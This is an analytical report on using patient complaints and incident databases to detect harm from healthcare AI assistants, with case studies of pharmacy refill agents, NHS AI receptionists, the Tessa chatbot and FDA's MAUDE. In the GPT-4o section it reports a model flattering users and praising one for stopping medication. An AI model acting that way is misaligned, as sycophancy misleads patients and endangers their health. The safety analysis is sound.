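# Customer complaints as a safety signal for conversational AI in pharmacies and clinics

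## How harm from a healthcare AI assistant becomes a complaint

Conversational AI in healthcare is software that talks or exchanges messages with patients in ordinary language. Pharmacies use it to take refill requests, and clinics use it to answer the phone, book appointments and collect the symptoms that determine how soon a patient sees a doctor. When the system makes a mistake, the operator's figures may look normal because the call ended and the request went through. The operator then learns of the mistake only if a patient or staff member reports it.

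People can report a problem with a healthcare AI assistant through a complaint or an incident report. A complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction from a patient, carer or member of staff, whether or not it mentions harm, such as "Your machine is useless." An incident report is a structured account, filed with an organisation or an authority, of an event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. For example, a pharmacist might report on a form that the phone agent ordered 10 mg tablets for a patient who takes 5 mg, and that a technician caught the error at the counter.

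### The systems and what can go wrong

A refill phone agent replaces a pharmacy's touch-tone menu. The caller says what she needs, and the software matches her words to a prescription on file, then places the order or passes the call to staff. Lumistry (2026), which sells such an agent, promotes it as a way to cut the routine calls that pharmacy teams handle. Kore.ai, another vendor, reports more than a million pharmacy calls a day at a single American chain (*National Pharmacy Scales Voice AI for High-Volume Prescription Support*). The agent's errors are mostly ones that any refill desk can make, such as ordering the wrong drug or strength, ordering something the patient does not need, or failing to tell her that a refill is ready. Customers of the Kinney Drugs chain have described such errors to journalists (Valley News, *Vermont pharmacy AI struggles with medical accuracy*, 2026).

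In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions itself, under a state programme that waives certain laws for AI companies. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked in March for a halt, because some of the medicines can have side effects or interact with other drugs. The scale is still small, with the AI completing fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

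AI receptionists do the equivalent job in clinics. Emma, which QuantumLoopAI supplies to general practices in England, answers every call immediately, asks why the patient is ringing, takes a name, date of birth and address, and sends the practice a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what to do. Emma does not make diagnoses, according to *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) by the patient watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, so the main danger is that a message arrives garbled or not at all. One patient quoted in The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* could not make the system understand, hung up and did not try to book again. If that patient had a condition that needed treatment, the harm is the delay in getting it.

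Symptom and triage chat asks patients what is wrong and sorts them by urgency. The Next Web reports that England's health service plans to build it into the NHS App. Such a system can tell someone with an emergency to wait or send someone with a cold for tests. It can also fail to pass information on to the doctor. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* includes many accounts, one of them from a patient whose practice used a triage system called Anima. The patient said that details entered there several times failed to reach the GP.

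The newest group is the assistants inside patient portals and pharmacy apps, which answer questions about a person's own prescriptions, results and appointments. CVS, the American pharmacy company, hopes more than 90 million people will use its service, its chief executive said in Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026). A wrong answer about a dose from one of these assistants can harm a patient without a pharmacist or receptionist being involved in the exchange.

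In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI ranked chatbots first among its ten hazards for 2026. It cited the scale of use (more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, by OpenAI's count), the lack of regulation or validation for medical use, and the confident tone in which chatbots give wrong answers. In one of ECRI's examples, a chatbot approved a position for a surgical electrode that would have put the patient at risk of burns. AI also led the list in 2025 and came fifth in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive.

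The ranking is only indirectly relevant to a refill line, though. ECRI tested general chatbots and left out those built as health applications, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI also ranks hazards by how urgent its experts judge them to be, which may not match how often or how badly they hurt people.

### Five steps, and what drops out at each

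A usable report requires five things to happen in order: the harm occurs, someone notices it, that person links it to the AI, they find and use a channel to report it, and whoever receives the message files it as a safety matter rather than as poor service.

Many errors never lead to a complaint because, by luck, they hurt nobody. Healthwatch England heard from a person with a rash and pain who was told by ChatGPT that it might be shingles. Mild shingles can clear up without treatment, but the person had Lyme disease, which needs prompt treatment, and happened to be treated the same day. Someone who got the same answer and waited could have been harmed. Incident reports are meant to capture near misses like this one, but complaints seldom do.

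Errors by an AI assistant can be hard to notice. A patient may not discover that a refill notice never came until the tablets run out. A wrong refill can also look right. The Kinney customer in the Valley News account kept approving orders because she assumed she must have run out. Professionals have trouble too. ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, and asked whether they had met an AI output in the past year that they believed to be incorrect or misleading. About 31% had, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The sample is small, but the share who were unsure is striking given their jobs. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

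A person who has noticed the harm must then connect it to the AI. They cannot do so if they do not know that an AI was involved, and some Kinney customers learned about the AI phone agent only when it answered their call. Customers also cannot identify the source of an error from the medicine alone. Automatic refill programmes without AI also send out medicines that a doctor has stopped, or old doses after a doctor has changed them, so the same wrong tablets could come from the phone agent, the pharmacist, the prescriber or an outdated record. The Anima patient worked out that the triage system had lost the details, but another patient might have concluded that the GP was not listening.

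Most people who have a poor experience of care never complain formally. Among adults in England who had a poor experience of NHS care, 56% took no action and 9% made a formal complaint, according to Healthwatch England's *A pain to complain* (2025). The poll covered 2,650 such people, according to Healthwatch Trafford's *NHS complaints system lets people down, warns patient champion* (2025). Of those who did not complain, 30% thought the NHS would not see their concern as serious enough. In 2014, 39% of people asked a similar question said they had complained formally. If the two polls are comparable, an operator with an unchanged rate of harm would have seen its formal complaints fall by about three quarters over the decade.

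Some patients leave a practice instead of complaining. The Next Web reports that a woman recovering from a stroke registered with another practice after an AI receptionist in South Yorkshire could not understand her speech. Healthwatch Doncaster observes that people who leave do not appear in the complaints figures. It also found that some practices let patients request a human to answer their calls only by email or online form, which shuts out the people most likely to need one. A complaints process that accepted only emails or online forms would shut out the same people.

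Evidence of harm can also be lost at the last stage, when the operator records calls and sorts complaints. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain who could not get the system to understand her, was told to go to an emergency department, and hung up in tears. The practice's reports listed that call as answered. Complaints that do arrive can be misclassified. "It can't understand my accent" sounds like a complaint about convenience, and a busy manager will probably file it as one. But Emma asks callers to spell out words because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug, so the same complaint from someone ordering a prescription describes a medication hazard.

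The losses compound from step to step. If half of the remaining cases dropped out at each of the four steps after the harm, one harmful event in sixteen would produce a usable report. The one-half figure is only an illustration, and estimates of the real share come later. A change at any step alters the number of reports even when the rate of harm stays the same. For example, a newspaper story that tells patients they have been talking to an AI will raise the number, and a clumsier complaints form will lower it. The losses are also uneven, because people with strong accents, impaired speech or no internet access are more likely to have trouble with the system and, often for the same reasons, less likely to get a complaint through. Complaints can therefore make a system look safest for the very patients it serves least well.

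### Waiting for reports and looking for harm

Drug safety has worked with similarly incomplete evidence for more than sixty years. In 1961 the Australian doctor William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* about thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that he had seen malformations in about 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy, compared with the usual 1.5%. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, thalidomide affected an estimated 12,000 infants, 40% of whom died.

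Governments responded by organising the reporting of adverse drug reactions, which until then had depended on a doctor deciding to write a letter. The World Health Organization started an international programme for pooling reports in 1968 with ten member countries, and it had 165 by 2019, according to *WHODrug*. In 1993 the United States added MedWatch, a single route for professionals and consumers to report serious events, according to *Adverse drug reaction reporting and monitoring*.

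This surveillance method, called spontaneous reporting, relies on people to report harm instead of searching for it in records or transcripts. It collects reports of adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. A patient who gets dizzy the day after an AI agent handled her refill has had an adverse event, even if the tablets were correct and she had skipped breakfast. Such reports can generate a hypothesis about a drug and an event, according to *Pharmacovigilance*, but testing it requires other data.

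Reports amount to a signal when they suggest a new or increased harm strongly enough to justify investigation, even if they don't prove its cause. McBride's letter about thalidomide was a signal, but a retrospective study showing the correlation did not appear until 1973, long after the drug had left pharmacies in Germany and Britain. The harm was unusually easy to notice because the limb defects thalidomide caused were otherwise so rare that a handful stood out. Wrong doses and late refills were common long before AI assistants answered the phone, so a few extra ones are easy to miss.

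The computer scientist Ehud Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices but have no comparable rule for AI chatbots. Several websites collect voluntary reports of chatbot incidents, but most people have never heard of them.

Reiter also describes how researchers have looked for harm. Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric notes covering 1.5 million people in Denmark for mentions of chatbots and found 38 cases in which chatbot use had done harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions. The search didn't depend on anyone complaining or filing a form, but it could find only what a clinician had noticed and written down. Brodeur and colleagues avoided relying on clinicians' notes by having physicians watch while 100 patients used a Google system to prepare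 for an appointment. The physicians stopped no sessions, but in three they added safety information or corrected a minor error. It seems very unlikely that any of those three patients would have complained.

Doctronic says its results show no adverse events, though Nonalgorithmic notes that this figure is the company's own. If the company was waiting for reports, a failure at any of the five steps could explain why none arrived. Even with perfect detection, finding no events in *n* cases puts the upper 95% limit on the true rate at roughly 3/*n*, so a clean record over 600 renewals would still be compatible with harm in about one renewal in 200.

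ECRI is now trying both approaches. It says that healthcare has no central way to track how often AI tools go wrong, and it has opened its problem-reporting network, which dates from 1972, to errors and near misses involving AI. The network has begun to receive reports, and ECRI also has a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration to help work out how to measure the performance of AI devices in daily use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

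### An invented pharmacy chain

Suppose a pharmacy chain's AI takes 50,000 calls a month. In a usual month, the chain receives 4 complaints about a wrong drug, a wrong dose or a missed refill (one per 12,500 calls). The supplier then updates the software. The next month, the AI takes the same number of calls, but the chain receives 12 such complaints (about one per 4,200 calls).

The update may have tripled the errors, but complaints could also have risen from 4 to 12 for other reasons. The update might have added a sentence telling callers that they are speaking to an AI, which would lead more patients to link an old kind of error to the AI. A new manager might have started filing complaints as "wrong dose" that the previous one filed as "rude service". Counts this small also vary by chance, and 4 is only the chain's usual count. The 50,000 calls overstate the number of chances for a refill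 error, since some callers only want the opening hours and others ring several times before the system understands them. Some of the 12 complaints may also concern the old version of the software, because a patient who received the wrong strength in a ninety-day refill may not open the new bottle until weeks after the call.

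## Cases in which complaints exposed a failing assistant

In the summer of 2026, Kinney Drugs, a real pharmacy chain, faced much the same situation as the invented one. The chain, which has 97 pharmacies in Vermont and upstate New York according to Chain Drug Review's *‘Spirit of ownership’ sets Kinney’s culture apart*, started an AI refill assistant in May. It took the assistant off its phone lines in early August, after customers complained to the company and to a journalist. Doctors' practices in England, an American eating-disorder charity and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have also withdrawn conversational systems or updates to them after complaints. Most of these withdrawals were rollbacks, meaning a return to an earlier version of the AI or to the fallback, the service patients get when the AI is off.

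### Kinney Drugs and Burt

Kinney named its assistant Burt, after the chain's founder. It had already given the name to a website chatbot that told people which vaccines they could have. The new Burt, built by the Texas company Synerio, answered the phone, took refill requests, and contacted patients to ask whether they wanted a refill. It replaced a touch-tone menu that had let callers reach a pharmacist. Kinney treated customers who had given it a phone number as having agreed to deal with Burt unless they opted out, and its terms warned that Burt's information might be wrong or misleading.

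Alfred (2026) described the problems at length on 29 July in *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency*, drawing on interviews with nearly a dozen customers of stores in both states. Besides the wrong dosages, unneeded refills and missed notices, customers described longer waits for the pharmacy to process prescriptions and longtime accounts that the system could not find. Kathy Callaghan, the customer who kept approving refills because she assumed she had run out, could not make out the name of the drug when Burt called. She ended up with four bottles of a drug she takes twice a week. Maria Aveni, who has worked as an anaesthesiologist, had to wait for a medicine her doctor had ordered and was relieved that it was not lifesaving. She now goes to the pharmacy in person for refills, which some customers in rural areas cannot do.

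Kinney told Alfred that it knew some patients were frustrated, "especially during rollout", and that it was reviewing each concern and trying to reach each patient. One of its directors said Burt was reducing calls to the pharmacies. Customers said they were turning to the pharmacists more often than before. Both can be true, because a customer who gives up on the phone and goes to the counter reduces the number of calls but adds to the pharmacist's work.

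On 5 August, a week after the story, Callaghan rang for a refill and a pharmacist answered. Two days later Kinney's president, John Marraffa, told the television station WCAX that the chain had pulled Burt back. VTDigger, the news site that had published Alfred's story, reported that phone calls had returned to the touch-tone menu, while Burt kept sending refill texts to patients who opted in. In its account of the interview, Marraffa conceded that Kinney had not got the customer experience right but defended the tool's security. The phrase "customer experience" describes a tiresome voice on the phone much better than it describes a wrong dosage.

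It is hard to say how much the publicity mattered. Customers had already complained to the company directly (one of them, Dave Bellini, called its corporate office), and Kinney was reviewing complaints before the story ran. But Kinney was still defending Burt in late July, and the phones changed within days of publication. The number of complaints behind the decision is not public either. An AI vendor wrote of "hundreds" on its website, but neither Kinney nor VTDigger has given a figure, and "nearly a dozen" is only the number of customers who talked to a journalist.

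Burt may not have caused everything that customers blamed on it. A former customer wrote in an online discussion that Kinney had recently moved to central filling, and that this had frustrated people more than anything else. In central filling, one large site fills a chain's prescriptions and ships them to the stores, so a customer who used to get tablets the same day may have to come back the next day. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but central filling would explain delayed prescriptions better than Burt does. American doctors send most prescriptions straight to the pharmacy's computer, and a phone assistant has no obvious way to delay those, except by sending so many confused customers to the counter that the staff fall behind. Kinney had also taken on patients from Rite Aid, a chain that closed, and Chain Drug Review mentions thousands of transferred prescriptions. Neither change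 explains a phone call in which a patient approves a refill of something she has plenty of.

### Emma in English doctors' practices

One practice in South Yorkshire installed the AI receptionist Emma because, every time it surveyed its patients, their top complaint was that they could not get through on the phone. The practice still uses Emma, and Healthwatch Doncaster reports that it is going well there. When complaints come in, a practice has to weigh Emma's failures against those of the old phone line.

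Most of what is public about Emma's failures comes from two local Healthwatch organisations. Healthwatch Doncaster spent six months talking to practice managers, receptionists and patients across South Yorkshire, and also used feedback sent in by people who had struggled. Its section on patients' experiences includes only problems that more than one person raised at more than one practice, which reduces the risk of relying on one unusual call. However, it gives no count of patients, and Healthwatch Doncaster's summary lists the research method only as "general feedback". Healthwatch Doncaster also warns in the report that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong.

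Healthwatch Rotherham went out to community groups, including older people and veterans, and paid particular attention to people who find digital tools difficult, according to Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026). This is a good way to hear from patients who would never fill in a complaints form, but it gives a poor estimate of the share of all patients who have trouble, because it reaches the people most likely to have it.

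Healthwatch Rotherham also publishes some of the comments it receives each month. *You said, we did July 2026* (2026) covers a month in which 95 people contacted the organisation, about matters ranging from dentists to cancelled hip replacements. One commenter said that a practice's AI receptionist excluded an elderly mother who did not know how to use it. *You said, we did August 2026* (2026) includes a more detailed complaint from someone whose wife speaks Urdu but no English. The AI assistant, Emma, would not change language, and the couple could not get through to a receptionist. When the commenter rang to check, Emma acknowledged that the caller spoke Urdu but said it could currently speak only English.

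Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says the system supports 17 languages besides English. That claim and the complaint may both be accurate. Healthwatch Doncaster found that each practice controls whether Emma speaks other languages, and that nobody at one practice knew of anyone ever using the function. The Rotherham practice may have left the setting off, which might take minutes to fix, or Urdu may not be among the 17 languages, in which case the practice needs another route for Urdu-speaking patients. In either case, a woman could not reach her doctor by phone, and the complaint was enough to show that something needed checking.

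Trouble with accents came up most often in the Doncaster research. One patient could not make her answers understood in four separate calls, and a practice manager said that Emma could not handle a patient's postcode. The woman recovering from a stroke changed practices because Emma could not understand her. She also needed the speakerphone because she could hold the handset with only one hand, but Emma asked her not to use it, The Next Web reports. Older patients told Healthwatch Doncaster they were frightened that Emma would cut them off if they said the wrong thing. Patients without a smartphone could not use a link, and suppliers admitted that saying so at the start of a call would not automatically put them through to a person.

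At the practice that first called in Healthwatch Doncaster, patients who could not use Emma queued outside before the doors opened at eight and took the same-day appointments. People still answering Emma's questions on the phone then found that none were left, and accused the others of queue jumping. Aggression towards the receptionists rose sharply. The practice responded by ending same-day bookings in person, which closed the one route that had worked for people who could not manage the phone. It has since turned Emma off. A manager who sorted the complaints by subject would have found them under "appointments" and "staff", and might not have looked at the phone system.

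The practice that the stroke patient left stopped using its system, as did one in Sheffield. In West London, the Gordon House practice gave the supplier of its assistant, Emma, two months' notice. *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, by Rory Cellan-Jones, a journalist and patient there, describes how the practice reached the decision. Its receptionists had been taking 350 to 400 calls a day, and five of the six it had recruited since the previous July had left. Emma ended the 8 a.m. rush, but it recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza". When a patient said "I need medication", it did not ask which one, so staff had to ring back. Patients learned how to get Emma to transfer them to a human, and the queues returned.

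Gordon House had prepared carefully by talking to large practices that were happy with Emma, testing it on a trial number, and training its staff. But the practice still did not know how its own patients would react once they had to use the system every time they rang. Receptionists read the transcripts, though, so they could see garbled names and missing medicines without waiting for a patient to complain.

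A Barnsley practice had the opposite experience. Staff morale "went through the floor" at the start, the local accent caused real problems, and the manager wanted to stop. Six months in, she said she would do it again. If she had acted on the early complaints, she would have dropped a system she later judged worth having. However, this was the manager's judgement, and it did not include the views of patients who had left the practice by then.

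Healthwatch Doncaster attributes the difference between practices mostly to how they ran the system. In practices where Emma worked well, someone read its output, reported errors and checked that the changes worked, which Healthwatch describes as realistically a full-time job. Practices also choose how many times a caller must ask before reaching a person, and can list phone numbers that Emma never answers. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a handful of practices and no measurements. A practice that can spare a full-time employee to monitor Emma probably has fewer problems to begin with than one that installed it because its receptionists kept leaving. Gordon House fits the explanation less well, given its preparations.

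QuantumLoopAI told journalists that Emma is trained on a wide range of accents and transfers calls it cannot handle. It also said that anyone can ask for a member of staff at any time, though a practice may require callers to ask more than once. The company called feedback "overwhelmingly positive", with more than 90% of callers noticing an improvement, but Tech Times UK does not report how the company measured this. The figure would be most informative if it included people who hung up.

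Even if the 90% figure is accurate, everything Healthwatch heard could still be true. QuantumLoopAI says that Emma serves more than 2 million patients. If one in ten saw no improvement, that would be more than 200,000 people, easily enough to account for the failures described in two watchdogs' reports. Healthwatch Rotherham's manager, Kym Gleeson, also said that Emma had sped up call handling overall, but a system can shorten the average wait while still shutting some patients out.

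### Tessa and the GPT-4o update

In 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, began offering Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had tested an early version in a randomised trial with 700 women, and those who used it became less preoccupied with weight and shape than those on a waiting list. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot and wrote on Instagram that it had advised her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned and to measure her body fat with callipers. An official of the charity publicly called this a lie, then deleted the comment after seeing screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, also tried Tessa and got similar advice. The charity withdrew it on 30 May, about a day after Maxwell's post.

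The version of Tessa in the trial could give only prewritten answers. NPR reported in June 2023 that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had since added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The charity said it had not known about the change and would not have approved it, while Cass said it had kept to the contract. Either way, the trial had tested a different version from the one people were using. The charity's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen such advice before, but this is reassuring only if somebody had been reading the conversations.

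OpenAI's reversal in April 2025 was quicker and involved far more people. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of it flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. The BBC reported one in which ChatGPT praised a user for stopping their medication. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to curb the behaviour, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

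On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of what its checks had missed. Results had looked good in the standard tests and in the A/B tests, in which a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were favourable. OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

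One of the changes had been to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. This detail matters most for clinics, because a patient who is glad to hear that she can stop her tablets may well give the answer a thumbs-up. Unlike the ratings, the whole conversations that users posted let OpenAI read what the model had said and see what was wrong with it.

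### How the cases compare

The table sets the cases side by side. "Action" means the first change that the operator made in response.

| System | From launch to action | Who received the complaints | Role of publicity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burt, Kinney Drugs | About three months | The company, then a journalist | News story a week before the phones changed | Customers described wrong doses, unneeded refills and delays; no reported injury |
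| Emma, South Yorkshire | Varied by practice; no public dates | Practice staff and Healthwatch | Probably small; several practices stopped without a press campaign | Distress and abandoned bookings; no confirmed injury |
| Emma, Gordon House | No public launch date | Receptionists and doctors | A patient had blogged about it, but denies causing the decision | Extra work and frustration; no reported injury |
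| Tessa | About 15 months | The charity, through Instagram | Decisive; withdrawal about a day after the post | Dangerous advice confirmed; no confirmed injury |
| GPT-4o update | Three days | OpenAI, directly and on social media | Heavy from the first weekend | Sycophancy confirmed by the company; no confirmed injury |

The time from launch to action includes the time taken to detect a problem and the time taken to act on it. Tessa was available for more than a year before anyone made a complaint that the charity could not dismiss, and the charity then took it down within a day. Better detection would have helped its users. Kinney's customers said the problems began soon after the launch, so most of the three months was spent getting the company to act. They needed it to act sooner on their complaints.

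Operators also moved faster when they had an earlier system to return to. OpenAI still had the previous model, and Kinney could restore its touch-tone menu. Gordon House had to wait two months for its contract to end, and would then return to the overloaded phone line it had bought Emma to relieve. The eating-disorder charity was closing its staffed helpline in the same week that it withdrew Tessa, so people lost both services.

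Publicity helped because a customer with one surplus bottle may blame herself, but a reporter who hears the same story from several people can see a pattern. Publicity can also make one person's experience look like several. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) retold the Rotherham findings from the BBC and *The Guardian*, including the patient who hung up and gave up on booking. The Next Web also quotes that patient, so an operator that counted articles would have counted the same patient several times.

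Complaints about Emma often went to people who could not act on all of them. A practice can turn off its own system but does not see what happens at other practices. The regional health board cannot order practices to stop. Tech Times UK reported that Healthwatch Rotherham planned to send its findings to Healthwatch England, which would report to the health ministry. By that route, a complaint about a misheard medicine could take months to reach anyone who can see complaints from across the country.

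Lawsuits are slower still. People sued OpenAI in 2026 over medical advice from ChatGPT, but their claims are allegations that the company can contest and a court has to test. Before suing, a person must suffer a serious enough harm, connect it to the chatbot and find a lawyer. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, gives people two years to file most personal injury claims. The company may have replaced the model several times before anyone files a case. A lawsuit can eventually produce internal records and sworn testimony that a complaints desk would not obtain, but far too late to give early warning of a failing assistant.

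### What a case report can establish

In medicine, a case report is a detailed account of what happened to one patient or a few. It can prove that a failure is possible. One genuine conversation in which Tessa recommends a calorie deficit proves that the chatbot can give that advice, however many good conversations surround it. A chatbot's failure is easier to check than a drug's because someone else can ask the same question and see whether the answer recurs, as Conason did. A pharmacy that records its calls can also listen to the one in the complaint.

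Case reports are also useful for finding failures that nobody thought to test for. A team testing a phone assistant would probably try strong accents, but would be less likely to think of a caller who needs the speakerphone because she can use only one hand, or of patients at the doorstep taking all the appointments while others are still on the phone.

Complaints cannot establish how common a failure is. Suppose Burt handled 50 calls a day at each of Kinney's 97 pharmacies for the ten weeks before Alfred's story, or about 340,000 calls. If only the 11 or so customers in the story were affected, and each had one bad call, the failure rate would be about one in 31,000, which is lower than at many refill desks staffed by people. If, for each customer in the story, another 999 had a bad call and never spoke to a journalist, the rate would be about 3%, and Kinney should have switched Burt off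 much sooner. Alfred's story would read the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Kinney would need to know the total number of calls or patients that the reported events came from (the denominator) and have some idea of how many events went unreported.

Establishing cause is also difficult. When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a symptom, they often stop the drug and see whether the symptom goes away, a test called dechallenge. An operator can do the same by rolling back the assistant. If Kinney's customers stopped getting refills they did not need once Burt no longer phoned them, that would suggest Burt was the cause. If doctors' orders were still slow in September, central filling or short staffing would become the better explanation. The test is imperfect, since complaints may also fall because newspapers have stopped covering the problem or because the angriest customers have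 left. It works best if the operator keeps counting errors directly after turning the AI off.

The Doncaster report contains one informal result of this kind. The practice where patients had queued at the door struggled to keep reception staff both before it installed Emma and after it turned Emma off. Emma had made the mornings worse, but it had not caused the staff shortage that led the practice to install it.

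## What official incident databases record

A clinic or pharmacy chain sees only its own complaints, but official databases pool reports from many organisations, so someone may notice that errors in different places have the same cause. The main American database for medical devices is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs. Researchers have found hundreds of reports about AI devices in it, nearly all concerning laboratory machines, glucose meters and scan-reading software. Companies whose software talks to patients seldom have to file reports.

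### From a complaint to MAUDE

Suppose a refill phone agent did count as a medical device, and a pharmacist told its manufacturer that a technician had caught a double-strength order at the counter.

A complaint goes first into the manufacturer's file. *§ 820.35 Control of records*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires manufacturers to record how they reviewed, evaluated and investigated complaints. In February 2026 the FDA added an international quality standard, ISO 13485, to these rules, according to AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026). Under that standard, any alleged shortcoming in a device's usability, safety or performance is a complaint, so a comment such as "It can't understand my accent" would belong in the file. The file is open to FDA inspectors but not to the public.

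The manufacturer then has to decide, often from a few lines of description, whether the event is reportable. Deaths and serious injuries are reportable if the device may have caused or contributed to them. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a malfunction is also reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. User error and poor labelling can count as causes too. The event may therefore be reportable even though the technician caught the mistake. If the tablets were a blood thinner, the manufacturer should report it, because the same mistake could kill the next patient, but a complaint about a mild antihistamine would probably go unreported.

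A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to file a report after becoming aware of a reportable event. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, the limit is five work days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Under section 803.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten work days.

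Doctors' offices and retail pharmacies, where AI now answers the phone, do not have to report even a death. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explicitly excludes doctors' offices from the "device user facility" category and does not list retail pharmacies in it. Staff in both can report voluntarily through MedWatch. The manufacturer's 30-day deadline runs from when it learns of the event, so a complaint that goes no further than the pharmacy counter does not trigger it.

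Reports that do reach the FDA appear in MAUDE without the patient's name. When Babic and colleagues wrote, the FDA was updating the database every three months. A manufacturer that took its full 30 days to report a problem could therefore have known of it for about four months before the report became public.

### When an assistant counts as a device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes several kinds of software, including software that gives a healthcare facility administrative support, such as scheduling appointments. A phone agent that matches a caller's words to a prescription on file and places the order looks much like administrative support, as does an automated receptionist that takes a message. Either can contribute to a patient getting the wrong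 strength of a dangerous drug, but the definition depends mainly on the software's intended use, not on the consequences of an error.

The line between administrative help and medical advice is harder to draw in a conversation than on a form. A caller who has ordered her refill may ask whether she can take two tablets tonight because she forgot yesterday's. If the agent answers, it is giving advice about treatment, whatever its maker intended. The FDA is interested in conversations that begin with general information and become more directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies that have classed their tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to check again, and includes administrative tools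 that also generate clinical content among those to recheck. Law firms earn money from such checks, but a company whose refill agent discusses doses might need one.

A symptom checker that tells a patient to go to an emergency department is a much stronger candidate for regulation, but the FDA's latest proposals don't settle whether it would be regulated. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not said which generative functions are devices.

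Companies have some reason to keep their products outside FDA regulation. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which composes its own answers. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer it interviewed, said that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that many companies were sticking to administrative products until the FDA clarified its requirements. One exception is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. It is in an FDA pilot that lets companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation.

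An operator that searches MAUDE for its refill agent and finds nothing has learned very little. Before treating the result as reassuring, it would need to ask the supplier whether the product is registered as a device and whether the supplier has ever filed a report.

### What researchers have found in MAUDE

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI to see whether the AI contributed to the events. It judged 108 of them (25%) to be potentially related to the AI and found that another 148 contained too little information to tell. If all 148 had involved the AI, the share would have been 60%. More reports of the same quality would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from what people wrote in the reports.

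Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two kinds of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. The text of the paper says that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This appears inconsistent with the paper's table, in which the four largest product groups make up 82%, but on either figure a few products account for most of the reports.

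Those products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues say their makers may simply be unusually diligent about reporting. Many of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were actually users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. MAUDE also does not record how often a device is used, so a reader cannot tell whether the 275 reports about the monitor came from ten thousand readings or a hundred million.

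Low counts can also mislead. A platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A ranking by number of reports would have put the platform near the bottom, but someone who read the two descriptions would probably want to know that day whether the fault had been fixed. An operator with few complaints therefore has good reason to read them all before counting them.

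MAUDE's categories are unreliable too. The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and 91% of the AI reports were malfunctions. Babic and colleagues found two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device. In another case, a patient with chest pain received a false negative result from a heart scan analysis. The company reported an injury, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the error. A researcher who counted injuries without reading further would have blamed the software.

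Reports often lack basic facts. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date (compared with about 22% for devices in general), and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation (compared with about 13%). A missing date is a particular problem with software because nobody can then work out which version the patient used. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of the evidence on harm from healthcare AI, cites an analysis in which 45% of the radiology products had received version updates.

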